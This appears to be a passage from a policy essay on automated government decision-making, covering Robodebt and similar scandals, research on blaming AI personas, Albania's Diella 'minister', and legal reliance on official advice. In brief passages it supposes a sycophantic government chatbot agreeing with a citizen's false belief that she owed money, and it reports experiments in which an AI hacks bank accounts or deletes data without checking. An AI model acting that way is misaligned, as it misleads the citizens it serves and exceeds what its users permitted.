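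Staff who dealt with the public often couldn't help. Australian compliance officers struggled with the online system and were told to send callers back to it. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the royal commission's finding of "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts and notifying people of them during the main online phase. Dutch officials had more power over a case but could not say why the model had picked it. As in any system-level bureaucracy, only the designers could correct an error for everyone, and claimants could not reach them.

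Legal review failed in opposite ways in Australia and the Netherlands. The Australian tribunal often gave the right answer, but only for the person who had appealed, and the department treated each defeat as an isolated mistake. The Dutch court's rulings applied generally, but for years they supported the tax authority's harshest reading of the law. A right to appeal was not enough in either country. Australians also needed someone with the power to apply the tribunal's rulings to every similar debt, while Dutch parents needed the court to interpret the law less harshly.

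Each institution could also shift responsibility to another. Australian ministers relied on the Ombudsman, who relied on the departments, where a senior official was misleading him. The government hired the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers to help fix the scheme but never took delivery of the firm's critical report. In Michigan, claimants sued the state in one court, and agency officials and contractors in another. Dutch ministers could cite the courts, and the courts could cite the strict law parliament had passed. This is the problem of many hands, and automation made it worse by removing the official whose name would once have been on the file.

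The software's share of the blame is disputed. Paul Henman, whom Carney cites, argues that Robodebt was not a technological failure and points to the culture of the public service. The false statements to Cabinet and the Ombudsman support his view, since people made them. But officers reviewing 20,000 files a year could not have produced 20,000 letters a week. Automation allowed an unlawful policy to reach half a million people, and it removed the employees most likely to notice that a debt made no sense.

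Carney doubts that, under the rules of the time, anything short of a change of government would have ended Robodebt if it had been just as unfair but lawful. Even with the law on the claimants' side, the courts took years. Carney notes that in 1977, before most of Australia's modern system of administrative review existed, the High Court ruled on a comparable dispute over unemployment payments within months.

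### Would a friendly assistant have helped?

The agencies, not human-like personas, caused these failures with bad rules, false assurances and demands that people could not answer. None of the three cases involved an assistant with a name and a friendly manner, so we can only infer what one would have changed.

If the Australian department had added a modern AI assistant to the scheme in September 2016, the woman in the worked example could have asked it why she owed A$5,525. An assistant with a correct account of the law could have told her that only her income in each fortnight counted, and helped her list the dates she had worked. It could also have asked everyone whether they had worked all year before they confirmed the annual figure, which might have prevented many false debts. A plain web form could have asked the same question, though, and neither would have reached people whose letters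 went to an old address.

An assistant could have helped more in Michigan, because not replying there could count as fraud. A text message with a simple way to reply might have saved people who no longer checked their accounts from a fraud finding. In the Netherlands, an assistant could have told a parent which document was missing, if officials had recorded it.

An assistant might also have given the Australian department an early warning, but the department would probably have treated it like the other warnings it soon received. If thousands of people had typed "I wasn't working then" in the first weeks, someone reading the conversations could have spotted the averaging error before the newspapers did in December. The main welfare organisation wrote to the minister that same month to explain what was wrong with averaging, and the tribunal later cancelled debts for the same reason. The royal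 commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically changed the scheme in early 2017.

The department would also have written the assistant's instructions. It was telling the public that it had not changed how it assessed income, so the assistant would probably have said the same in a kinder tone. The assistant might have asked, "Did you earn A$26,000 last year?" and thanked the woman for saying yes, even though that answer was enough to create the debt. If she had then assumed she had been overpaid, a sycophantic model might have agreed.

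A polite, human-like agent could also have delayed the end of Robodebt. The scheme ended because a few people refused to accept what the department told them and found lawyers. Its debt notices explained nothing, which made appeals difficult but also made people suspicious. A fluent, sympathetic but wrong explanation from an agent might have persuaded some of them to pay. Others might have mistaken the conversation for a formal complaint and never lodged an appeal.

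## Whom do citizens blame when a government AI is wrong?

An agent that talks people out of appealing may also affect whom they blame once they learn it was wrong. The man who missed his pension supplement might be angry with the assistant, the department, the contractor that built the software, or himself for not checking. The assistant's name and friendly manner could lead people to blame it instead of the department, or could make the department look worse for giving a caseworker's job to a machine.

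### Two predictions about a persona

In *The Blame Game* (2011), the British political scientist Christopher Hood described how officeholders protect themselves from blame. He argued that people blame someone when they see a harm as avoidable and hold a particular person or organisation responsible for it. Officeholders can dispute the harm or make excuses. They can also delegate risky work to a contractor or a separate agency, or adopt fixed procedures so that nobody seems to have made a choice. Any AI system offers some of the protection that delegation and fixed procedures provide. A human-like persona might add to it, because people can blame a delegate only if they notice that there is one.

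Leaders who blame an algorithm do not always escape blame themselves. In 2020 Stanford Medical Center's priority list for Covid-19 vaccines included some administrators and remote workers but only 7 of more than 1,300 resident doctors. Its leaders apologised and pointed to "very complex algorithms", as Joo recounts in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*. Protesters chanted "Algorithm sucks", but some also carried signs reading "We don't trust them".

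A name and a character might have made the excuse more convincing. Psychologists who study mind perception distinguish agency, the ability to plan and choose, from experience, the ability to feel. People usually credit AI with some agency and hardly any experience. They also tend to put more blame on someone who they think foresaw the harm or could have acted differently, so a chatbot that seems to have intentions and feelings should attract more blame than a plain one. Cheng and colleagues warn that people may come to hold AI systems morally responsible if the systems claim to have feelings or free will.

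The opposite prediction is that a human-like persona increases blame on the agency by raising citizens' expectations. Mercieca and Castillo (2026), in *Who is to blame when AI fails?*, note that human-like features in customer service chatbots raise people's expectations of competence, responsibility and accountability. If the same is true in government, a citizen who expected the service of a caseworker and got a wrong answer has reason to blame the agency both for the mistake and for giving the job to a machine.

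Blame can also fall on someone who had little control over the error. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. In a public agency, that person could be the helpline worker who takes over from the chatbot or the official who presses a button to accept the computer's proposal.

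### Giving the machine a character

Joo comes closest to testing a persona. In the first of three studies, all run in early 2022, 180 people read stories based on real incidents, such as an AI that put high-status people first in line for vaccines. They divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. Each additional point on a seven-point scale of how much mind people perceived in the AI was associated with about 4 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and 3 points less for the company. Because this was a correlation, Joo then varied the AI's character.

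In the second study, 163 people read about an AI that had set the order of vaccinations at a university, or one that had censored important news. One group read about an unnamed program, and the other read about an AI with a human persona. In the vaccine story, this was Tay, a tall man of 30 who liked hiking and coffee and had a dog. The persona raised blame of the AI by 0.66 points on a seven-point scale but didn't detectably change blame of the programmers, the company or the government.

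In the third study, 101 participants read a story about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. Some read that the AI was called Tony and liked to play the guitar. Participants again divided 100% of the responsibility, and those who read about Tony assigned more to the AI and less to the company than those who read about a nameless AI. Both differences only just passed a one-sided statistical test, which is easier to pass than the usual two-sided one. Participants still blamed the company more than Tony.

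Joo measured blame as a share of the total, which may explain why the company benefited in one experiment and not in the other. If a citizen rates her blame of an agency at 6 out of 7 and of its plain chatbot at 2, the agency has 6/8, or 75%, of the total. She might rate a chatbot with a persona at 4 and the agency still at 6. The agency's share would then fall to 6/10, or 60%, although she blames it as much as before. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) describes how someone can blame an AI system to show commitment to a shared norm and, at the same time, blame its developers to condemn what they did. A smaller share is therefore weak evidence that people blame the organisation less.

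Joo's groups also differed in more than the persona. Tony was described as able to make "intentional decisions", which is a claim about his abilities rather than his character. In the vaccine story, Tay "determined the order" of vaccinations, while staff used the nameless program to determine it. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, report that such wording affects how people assign responsibility to an AI and its makers. A press office could therefore influence blame without any avatar, by writing "Bobbi gave a wrong answer" instead of "our software gave a wrong answer".

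A system's actions also affect how people judge it. In an experiment reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a user asked an AI to make money, and it did so by hacking bank accounts. Participants blamed the AI more than the user, who had asked for nothing harmful and had not chosen the method. This suggests that a government agent that carries out transactions will attract more blame than one that only quotes official guidance, whatever the agents are called.

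These results probably apply only partly to government. A persona is likely to draw some blame to a public agency's chatbot too, because that effect depends on how people see the machine. There is less reason to expect the agency to escape blame. Even in Joo's experiments, the company's benefit depended on how she asked the question. Her questions about government also concerned policymakers in general, not a department that had used Tay on its own cases.

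### Public errors by officials and by algorithms

Experiments set in public services mostly compare AI with people and don't vary how human the AI seems. In *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025) asked 2,483 people in the Netherlands about discrimination by a public organisation. Respondents held the organisation no less responsible when an algorithm had discriminated than when a human had.

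The sample appears to be good. *On accountability of public agencies (automated vs non-automated decision-making)* (Busuioc and Weißmüller, 2025) describes what is probably the same survey, which went to one randomly chosen adult per household from an existing panel in spring 2023 and had an 82% response rate. But respondents had lived through the childcare benefits scandal, so they may have been quicker than others to look for the organisation behind an algorithm.

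*The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information* (Tao, Wan and Wen, 2025) reports the opposite result from a Chinese experiment with 1,098 citizens. Participants blamed the authorities less for administrative errors when AI had made the decision or had only assisted a human official. They blamed the authorities more when they were given information about how deserving the victim was.

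The two experiments differed in many ways, so it is hard to say why their results disagree. One was about discrimination and the other about errors, and people may forgive a machine more easily for a miscalculation than for discrimination. The Dutch experiment measured responsibility, while the Chinese one measured blame. The two publics may also expect different things from their governments. For now, an agency in either country would be unwise to assume that its software will protect it from blame, or that the public will always reject the software as an excuse.

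Alon-Barkat and colleagues also found that people held the organisation more responsible if it had developed the algorithm itself than if an outside developer had. They warn that outsourcing could therefore weaken accountability, and public bodies often buy the language model behind their chatbot. A persona might reduce this effect by hiding the vendor, since a citizen who talks to "Bobbi" sees a police assistant and may never learn that a company supplied it. The Dutch experiment did not test this.

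Some evidence suggests that individuals escape blame by delegating to machines. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) describes a laboratory experiment with real money at a German university, where participants could delegate a task to an agent. Those whose machine agent caused a bad outcome were blamed less than those who had caused one themselves. Delegating to a human agent did not reduce blame. But participants delegated about equally often to machines and to people, so they don't seem to have chosen machines to avoid blame. If officials behave similarly, automation may protect them from blame even when they adopt it for other reasons.

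Citizens may blame an official who follows an algorithm's advice differently from one who hands over the whole task. Around 2,800 Americans read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian while driving drunk again. They blamed the judge slightly more if an algorithm had recommended probation than if the judge had decided alone. They also blamed the algorithm, but this did not reduce the blame they placed on the judge. In a later sample of 1,423 people, the extra blame was too small to distinguish from chance, but there was still no sign that the algorithm shielded the judge from blame, perhaps because people expected a judge to exercise judgment.

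None of these experiments compares how much people blame a human official, a plain algorithm and a human-like agent for the same public error. The effect of a persona on blame in government is therefore still unknown. The Dutch and Chinese results concern the use of AI itself, and Joo's results concern personas outside public agencies.

### One failure counts against other systems

After one system makes a mistake, people may also draw conclusions about others that have done nothing wrong. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) tested this in 13 studies with 3,724 participants recruited in the United States. In the first study, people read a news article about an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy whose home care had fallen from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that "an algorithm" had made the cut, and the others read that "a person" had. They then rated how likely an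 algorithm, or a person, employed by the state of Kentucky was to miscalculate.

Participants gave the Kentucky algorithm 5.32 and the Kentucky official 4.84 on a scale from 1 to 7. People who worked or had trained in technology showed a similar gap after reading about a Michigan couple falsely accused of unemployment fraud. Longoni and colleagues attribute the gap to a belief that algorithms are much alike. It disappeared when they told participants that states used different contractors and that the algorithms had little in common.

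Some of this generalising is reasonable, because two states may well buy the same software, whereas an Arkansas official's mistakes are little evidence about an official in Kentucky. The human version of the stories was also rather artificial, since several had one person calculating benefits for a whole state.

The studies measured expectations and trust, not blame, but the results matter for public services because people who expect an error may not apply. Parents who had read about a faulty algorithm said they would be less likely to apply for family welfare if their own state used one. They rated their likelihood of applying about one point lower on a seven-point scale than parents who had read about a faulty official. The difference was half a point in a nationally representative sample asked about disability benefits. The questions were hypothetical, and a parent who needs the money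 may apply anyway.

Human oversight removed the effect. When people read that an algorithm would make a first calculation and a person would make the final decision, they expected no more errors than from a person working alone. But in Michigan, many fraud findings were wrong even when an employee had taken part. An agency could therefore reassure the public by adding an official who corrects few errors. That official could easily become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame when the next error is discovered.

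Longoni and colleagues did not name any of their algorithms. A distinctive persona might limit the damage from a failure if people concluded that "Emma" was unreliable but did not judge other government chatbots the same way. An agency might also benefit from retiring Emma after a scandal and bringing back the same model as "Alex". Both ideas follow from the researchers' explanation but remain untested.

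### Who takes over the machine's share

An AI system cannot pay compensation, so any fault that people assign to it must be reassigned to someone else before a court can act on it. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined who receives that fault. In the study, 199 Americans acted as jurors in cases of harm involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping and the loss of a firm's data. None of the cases involved a government. The participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that ran the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself.

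About 36% of participants gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. One participant assigned 65% of the fault to an AI because it had deleted business data "without checking with anyone first", and saw no separate fault in the company. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and asked everyone to divide the fault again, leaving the AI out.

One participant at first assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The participant later assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company, 45% to the user and nothing to the AI. The victim's share more than doubled, while the company's fell from 40% to 30%. It would have risen to 55% if the company had taken over its AI's share.

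At least part of the AI's share of the blame moved to the victim or the user in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI. Some of this was only rescaling, because the remaining shares had to add up to 100%. The shift was larger than a proportional increase for everyone would produce in 26 of 95 cases. Such shifts can reduce a victim's compensation. Under a rule that deducts the victim's share of the fault, someone with a loss of US$100,000 recovers US$90,000 if he is 10% at fault and US$75,000 if he is 25% at fault.

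The man with the pension supplement is in a worse position than the victims in these cases because he is also the user, who typed the question and relied on the reply. Any blame that moves from the assistant to the user or to the victim falls on him. People might well say he should have checked, and a plain warning that AI makes mistakes might encourage that view.

Nguyen and colleagues did not vary how human-like the AI was, but they asked participants how much agency and feeling they saw in the AI systems they used every day. The answers were at most weakly related to how much participants blamed the AI in the stories (correlations of about 0.1). This is slight evidence against the idea that people blame machines because they see minds in them. The test was indirect, though, because participants rated their own chatbots rather than the AI in the stories. Two-thirds of participants also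 saw no capacity for pleasure or pain in their chatbots.

### Blame without accountability, and accountability without blame

Blame is a judgment anyone can make in private, while accountability in Bovens's sense needs a forum that can act on such a judgment. Either can occur without the other.

The pensioner may correctly work out that the department is responsible for what its assistant told him, but he still has no decision to appeal against. Most of the Dutch respondents could likewise identify the right organisation and still not know how to get an answer from it.

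The woman who lost her housing benefit might blame the assistant that told her nothing could be done. If she still objects to the decision letter in time, blaming the wrong party does no harm, because the reviewer will look at the "good reason" rule and her discharge letter, not her opinion of the software. Similarly, the court cases that ended Robodebt succeeded years before the royal commission established which officials had misled whom.

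*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) treats AI as an active entity without moral status that people in a bureaucracy use. On this view, democratic legitimacy depends on all of those people being answerable to elected officials. A citizen's fury at an AI agent such as "Emma" matters less when that accountability is in place. Without it, the department may respond to public anger with an apology and a new avatar but leave the error uncorrected.

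### Complaints, appeals and votes

Misplaced blame is most likely to do harm where nothing happens unless the citizen decides whom to complain to. Someone angry with the assistant might press the thumbs-down button under its reply, or type a furious message, and believe he has complained. If he blames himself, he will probably do nothing. Misplaced blame is less of a risk when a citizen objects to a formal decision, because the letter should name the authority and explain how to object.

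These are inferences, because the experiments did not count complaints or appeals. The closest evidence is that Longoni and colleagues found an effect on willingness to apply for benefits, but a person can avoid a service without blaming the wrong body for its failures. Agencies could learn more from their own records, for example by checking how many people who received a wrong answer later complained, and to whom.

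There is a little more evidence on votes. PoliSciData's *Administrators vs. Politicians* summarises survey experiments about American small-business loans and food inspections. Bad results made people less willing to vote for the politician in charge, but this effect was smaller when they could identify a particular administrator as responsible. In the experiment with the judge, people were as willing to vote for a judge who followed the algorithm's advice as for one who rejected it.

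A politician might be able to blame a named agent in place of an identifiable administrator, especially if the agent has a title, like Albania's Diella. But the administrators in those experiments were human, and a minister can publicly dismiss a human one. Voters may be less willing to accept that a chatbot was in charge, and they may ask who appointed it.

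## What happened when Albania made a chatbot a minister?

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a cabinet that included Diella, the AI assistant on the government's website, as minister of state for artificial intelligence. He wanted it to oversee public procurement, the contracts through which a state buys roads, medicines and software. Firms compete for these contracts in tenders, and Rama promised that tenders would be "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). In November 2026, he still described most of Diella's procurement work as something it would do in the future.

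### From the chat window to the cabinet

Diella, whose name comes from the Albanian word for sun, began in January 2025 as a text chatbot on e-Albania, the portal where Albanians apply for official documents and services. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built it with Microsoft. It runs on OpenAI's language models, and AKSHI wrote the scripts that guide its replies. Citizens typed what they needed, and the chatbot directed them to the right service. A later version, Diella 2.0, added a voice and a moving image of a woman in the folk costume of Zadrima, in northern Albania. The actor Anila Bisha provided the face and the voice.

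By mid-2025 Diella had helped people reach more than 36,000 documents and nearly 1,000 services. The chatbot depended on the portal, whose existing software still produced the documents. Someone who knew which certificate she wanted could have ordered it without the chatbot. Diella nevertheless got credit for the portal's work as well as the chatbot's, and the Tirana Times wrote that Diella had "processed electronic paperwork and reduced delays".

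The title of minister implied that Diella had moved from the lowest level of delegation, providing general information, to the highest, making decisions, but there is little sign that the software did so. In February 2026 the IT expert Besmir Semanaj said there was no public evidence that Diella had become an autonomous decision-maker (Shehu, 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*). The persona developed faster than the software's role, and in October 2025 Rama announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 children, meaning AI assistants for members of parliament.

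### What Diella does in procurement

On 17 November 2026 the government presented a new procurement model, in which a central purchasing body buys on behalf of ministries. Diella introduced the reform in a video message, 24 Orë's *Më pak burokraci* reported. Rama then said that firms would no longer have to collect paperwork for a bid, because Diella would keep a virtual file on each business using data from more than 40 public registers. Diella would also oversee the technical specifications, the maximum price for each contract and the evaluation of bids. But it was still "being prepared" for this work, and the government was only now ready to start building the new electronic system, according to the text of his speech in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*.

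The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, has set a target of using AI in procurement by autumn of the following year. She announced it when the purchasing body signed an agreement for six months of technical support from UNOPS, the United Nations' project and procurement office, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*. The announcement is undated but probably from 2026, which would make the deadline autumn 2027, two years after Diella became a minister.

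One account suggests that Diella has already achieved more. Koha, a Kosovan newspaper, reported that in December 2025 experts from the German Council on Foreign Relations credited the AI ministry with making tender decisions more efficient and impartial. That claim is hard to reconcile with Rama's speech eleven months later, or with Semanaj's assessment. The experts may have meant a narrower use of AI, or benefits they expected but had not yet seen.

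At the November event Rama also announced a second assistant with a man's name, Gjoni, which would soon handle "a series" of procurement processes alongside Diella. Gazeta Shqip's *Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni* quoted him as saying that losing bidders would be able to go through the documents of each process by hand, and that the decisions would again be human. This promise is more modest than the one in 2025 and better for accountability, since a firm that loses can ask a person to explain. The quality of the explanation will depend on what the documents contain. If they record only that Gjoni gave a bid 71 points and an official accepted the score, the process will be close to that of the Dutch grants office of the 1980s, where officials pressed a button to approve the computer's proposal.

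Even an evaluator that nobody can bribe may choose the wrong firm. Suppose a ministry wants 500 laptops, and a corrupt official requires an extra feature that only his friend's company can supply. Under the rules, the software correctly rejects two cheaper bids that lack the feature and awards the contract to the friend, who has bid just below the maximum price. Rama's plan to have Diella also oversee specifications and price limits is therefore sensible. To catch the trick, though, the system would need information showing that the ministry had no use for the feature, and that information would probably come from the ministry itself.

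### Who answered for Diella

Diella has no legal responsibility for any of this. Article 3 of the decree in which President Bajram Begaj appointed Rama as prime minister also made Rama directly responsible for Diella. Analysts said that this covered its "creation and functioning", according to Value the Markets' *Albania's prime minister appoints an AI-generated 'minister' to tackle corruption*. When journalists asked Begaj whether the arrangement violated the constitution, he did not describe Diella's role as a ministerial post. Legally, Diella therefore looks more like a project of the prime minister's than a minister.

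The decree helps by naming one person to hold to account when many organisations were involved. AKSHI, Microsoft and OpenAI were all involved in Diella, and local media cited by the Tirana Times also linked the project closely to the Tony Blair Institute, which advises governments. The decree is less useful to a firm that has lost a tender, because the firm needs to know which office made the award and where to appeal.

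Parliament was the first forum that could have questioned Rama about his AI minister. On 18 September 2025 he planned to outline his government's programme and introduce Diella, according to IntelliNews' *Albanian PM's presentation of AI 'minister' to MPs ends in chaos* (2025). Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* reported that he gave the avatar part of his speaking time, explaining that the decree made Diella one of his responsibilities. Screens in the chamber then showed a three-minute speech. It included the words "The Constitution speaks of institutions at the people's service", according to WTOP's *Albania's AI 'minister' makes its debut with an address to parliament* (2025). It also included a complaint that being called unconstitutional had "hurt" Diella.

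Whether a machine can hold ministerial office is a legal question, and the line about hurt feelings in Diella's video speech did not answer it. Diella has no feelings, so somebody must have written that line or at least allowed it. Ada Derana's *'Not here to replace people'* (2025) noted that it was unclear who had done so or how the video had been made. MPs could not ask a video follow-up questions, but they could have asked Rama who wrote the speech, who would set the rules for scoring bids, and which official would sign the contracts.

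Opposition MPs banged on their desks, and the speaker closed the session after 25 minutes without the usual debate. Newsday reported that the programme passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament while the opposition boycotted the vote. The opposition was therefore partly responsible for losing its chance to ask questions. Its largest party was already refusing to accept the result of the last election, so the session might have gone badly even without the avatar. But the avatar, which could not be questioned, took up three minutes of the session, and the cabinet took office without having to defend its programme.

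### The investigation into AKSHI

In December 2025 a special anti-corruption court placed senior AKSHI officials, including the director and deputy director, under house arrest. Prosecutors accuse the two of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, some in cash hidden in wine boxes. They also suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped and threatened with death in 2025 to make him drop his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) summarises these allegations from an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project.

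By August 2026 the director, the deputy director and two owners of technology companies faced charges, and more than €40 million in property, vehicles and money was under seizure orders. Prosecutors had not yet indicted any of the four, and the investigation was still open in mid-September, when ABC Color published *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) to mark Diella's first year in office. No court has established that the allegations are true. The suspect tenders do not include the contract to develop Diella, so the case is not evidence that anyone tampered with the assistant.

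The alleged kidnapping still matters to the promise of clean tenders. A losing bidder can appeal to have someone outside the agency review an award. If criminals can frighten a bidder into withdrawing an appeal, that review never happens, even if software scored the bids fairly. An AI assistant might flag that one firm had suddenly dropped a dozen appeals, but police or prosecutors would still have to find out why.

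AKSHI is under the prime minister's authority, as the Tirana Times noted, so Rama is politically accountable for both Diella and the agency that runs it. On the arrests, he has said that "we have to wait and see", Koha reported. That is a proper response about the guilt of two people who have not been tried, but a weaker one about how his office supervised AKSHI's contracts. Parliament can ask about that supervision whatever the courts decide.

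### The actor's lawsuit

Anila Bisha learned from a live broadcast that the government had made the chatbot with her face a minister. She says the contract she signed in December 2024 allowed her image and voice to be used for the e-Albania assistant for one year, and that nobody told her about the cabinet post. She sued the Council of Ministers, AKSHI, the private company involved in producing the avatar, and Rama. She wants €1 million in damages and asked the Administrative Court to suspend the use of her likeness until it rules. The government replied that the claim "has no basis".

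Elton Peppo, who teaches law at the University of Tirana, told Shehu that the dispute is mainly about personal data. Albanian law treats a person's face and voice as personal data, and using them after the agreed period or for another purpose is a breach. Much may therefore depend on whether making the assistant a minister counts as a new purpose or only a new title. The government presented the appointment as a world first, which doesn't help it argue that only the title changed.

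The court scheduled a hearing on the suspension for 23 February 2026. In August, IntelliNews was still reporting the claim and the government's denial but did not mention a ruling.

Bisha had no difficulty finding someone to sue, but she had a lawyer and a signed contract, which few chatbot users have. Strangers have called her "Minister Diella" in the street. She told Shehu she worried about what the avatar would say in parliament, where it spoke in her voice from a script she didn't control. A stock voice or a drawn face would have avoided this problem. An agency that wants a real person's likeness could ask for new consent each time it gives the persona a new role.

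### Reform or façade?

Rama told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reported. His government has said that Diella's decisions will be auditable, and in February the World Governments Summit in Dubai gave the project an award for innovation. His more substantial defence concerns procurement as a whole. He said in November that contracts negotiated without open competition had fallen from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% last year. In 2025, 23% of Albanian contracts attracted only one bid, compared with 32.3% in the European Union. He compared a tender scandal to a failed operation that makes the news while 60,000 successful ones do not.

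These figures may well reflect real progress, but Diella can have had little to do with it. The first comparison starts thirteen years before the chatbot existed, and Rama presented Diella as the next stage of a longer reform. The figures also count procedures and bids, so they don't measure how much money was involved or whether the bidding was honest. A large contract awarded without competition counts the same as a small one, and a tender with two bidders counts as competitive even if they agreed on the winner beforehand.

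The opposition says Diella hides corruption. Gazment Bardhi, who leads the Democratic Party's MPs, called it "a virtual façade". Newsday noted that the opposition did not explain how Diella would hide corruption. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, went further and described Diella as a smokescreen for a plan to embezzle public money. Prosecutors have so far alleged less than this. It is easier to support the more cautious criticism that Rama announced a cure for corruption without publishing how it would work, and that the announcement drew worldwide attention before there was anything to inspect.

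One Albanian predicted on Facebook that "the stealing will continue, but now the blame will go to Diella". Press coverage suggests that, so far, the persona has attracted scrutiny instead of deflecting blame. Reporters in several countries covered the procurement case at the IT agency because the agency had built the AI minister. Few people outside Albania would otherwise have read about it. However, press coverage does not measure Albanian opinion, and Diella has not yet made a tender decision that anyone could blame it for.

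### Diella and ordinary chatbots

Most government chatbots will never hold a cabinet post, and the dispute over Diella is about power and corruption rather than wrong answers. It therefore offers little evidence about whether giving a chatbot a name and a face helps someone get a birth certificate, or whether a pensioner would blame "Emma" or the department for bad advice.

Diella's move from assistant to minister shows how easily a government can change a persona's claimed role. It took a decree, a video and some publicity, but no demonstrated change in what the software could do. A tax office could similarly rename its "assistant" an "adviser" before anyone had tested whether it could give advice.

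Albania may also have better evidence on personas than any of the speeches. The same portal offered Diella first as text only and later with a voice and a face. AKSHI could therefore compare how many users completed an application in each period, although other changes to the portal would make the comparison less reliable.

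## Can a citizen rely on what a government chatbot said?

The title of minister gave Diella's statements no legal force, and an ordinary government chatbot's answers usually have none either. The man who missed his pension supplement had nothing to appeal against, because the reply he received was not a decision, although it sounded like one. The reply did not bind the department, which would have paid him if he had applied. He relied on the reply and did not apply, so he lost a year of payments.

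A wrong answer can also be too generous. Suppose the chatbot had told him that he could take a part-time job and keep the supplement. If the rules don't allow this, the department can stop his payments and perhaps reclaim some of them, even though he followed its chatbot's answer. Whether he can hold the department to that answer depends on where he lives. The leading cases involve a personnel clerk, a nursing home, a template letter and an airline, so applying them to a government chatbot takes some inference.

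### Wrong advice in the United States

Charles Richmond, a welder for the US Navy in San Diego, retired in 1981 because of poor eyesight. He received a disability annuity and drove a school bus part-time. In 1986 he had the chance to work overtime, so he asked a Navy personnel specialist how much he could earn without losing the annuity. The specialist told him that the payments would stop only if he earned at least 80% of his old job's pay two years in a row, and gave him an official form with the same rule. But Congress had cut the period to one year in 1982. Richmond earned US$19,936, which put him over the limit, and lost six months of payments worth US$3,993.

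In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), Richmond argued that the government should be "estopped", or prevented from going back on a statement he had relied on. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him. The Constitution allows the Treasury to pay out money only as Congress has authorised, and Congress had not authorised an annuity for someone who earned too much. If mistaken advice could create a right to payment, the court reasoned, officials who disliked a restriction could get round it by telling people that it didn't apply.

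Justice Stevens agreed with the result but called the constitutional argument "a red herring", because Congress had already set money aside for such annuities. Two other justices dissented, pointing out that Richmond had asked the right questions and received his answer both in person and in an official publication. He still lost, so a chat transcript is unlikely to be enough either. The ruling covers only claims for public money that a statute denies, but the Supreme Court noted that it had reversed every finding of estoppel against the government that it had reviewed. The Office of Personnel Management, which paid the annuity, has since cited the case in a dispute over annual leave, explaining that mistaken official advice cannot entitle anyone to a benefit that the law does not permit.

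Richmond had also asked the wrong agency. The board that heard his first appeal said that OPM, unlike the Navy, would presumably have told him about the new rule. America.gov's users could face the same objection, because the GSA operates the site but other agencies pay the benefits it describes.

The pensioner's claim is different because the law would have given him the money if he had applied. The Supreme Court rejected a similar claim in 1981, from a woman who had not applied for Social Security in time. In 1989 Congress changed the rule for people in her position. If "any officer or employee" of the Social Security Administration misinforms someone about their eligibility and they don't apply as a result, the agency treats them as having applied on the day of the mistake, or when they became eligible if that was later. An American pensioner who had spoken to a clerk could therefore recover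 his year of payments. It is less clear whether he could if he had asked a chatbot, which is neither an officer nor an employee.

### Clear promises in England

English courts can sometimes make a public body keep a promise under the doctrine of legitimate expectation. In 1999 the Court of Appeal stopped a health authority from closing the home where Pamela Coughlan and other severely disabled people lived. The authority had promised them a home there for life when it persuaded them to move in. It had the legal power to close the home, but the court found that breaking the promise would be so unfair that it would abuse that power.

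Few statements meet the standard for such a claim. In *MFK Underwriting* (1990), a case about tax advice, Lord Justice Bingham required a statement to be "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification". He also expected taxpayers to disclose all the facts, make it plain that they wanted a considered ruling, and say how they would use it.

A chatbot user can describe his circumstances in full, but he has no official to ask for a considered ruling. Before asking their first question, users of GOV.UK Chat see a notice that AI makes mistakes, which a court might also treat as a relevant qualification. Even if a promise is clear, courts will not normally order a public body to do something that its statutory powers don't allow. An English claimant in Richmond's position might therefore lose too.

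### A tax letter that nobody decided to send

An Australian taxpayer named Pintarich owed A$821,762.75 in tax and about A$344,000 in interest, and he asked the tax office to waive the interest. In December 2014 he received a letter accepting a lump sum of A$839,115.43, including interest, so he would have paid only about A$17,350 in interest. The tax office later told him that the letter was a mistake and that he owed more.

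In May 2018, two of the three judges in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) found that the tax office had not decided to waive a taxpayer's interest, because nobody had gone through the "mental process" of reaching a decision. An official had produced the tax office's letter to the taxpayer from a "template bulk issue letter" and could not change the wording or the interest calculation, according to Accountants Daily's *Fulsome survey of facts and evidence required*. The third judge, Justice Kerr, sided with the taxpayer. The High Court refused to hear an appeal that October because it had too little prospect of success, The Tax Institute (2018) reported.

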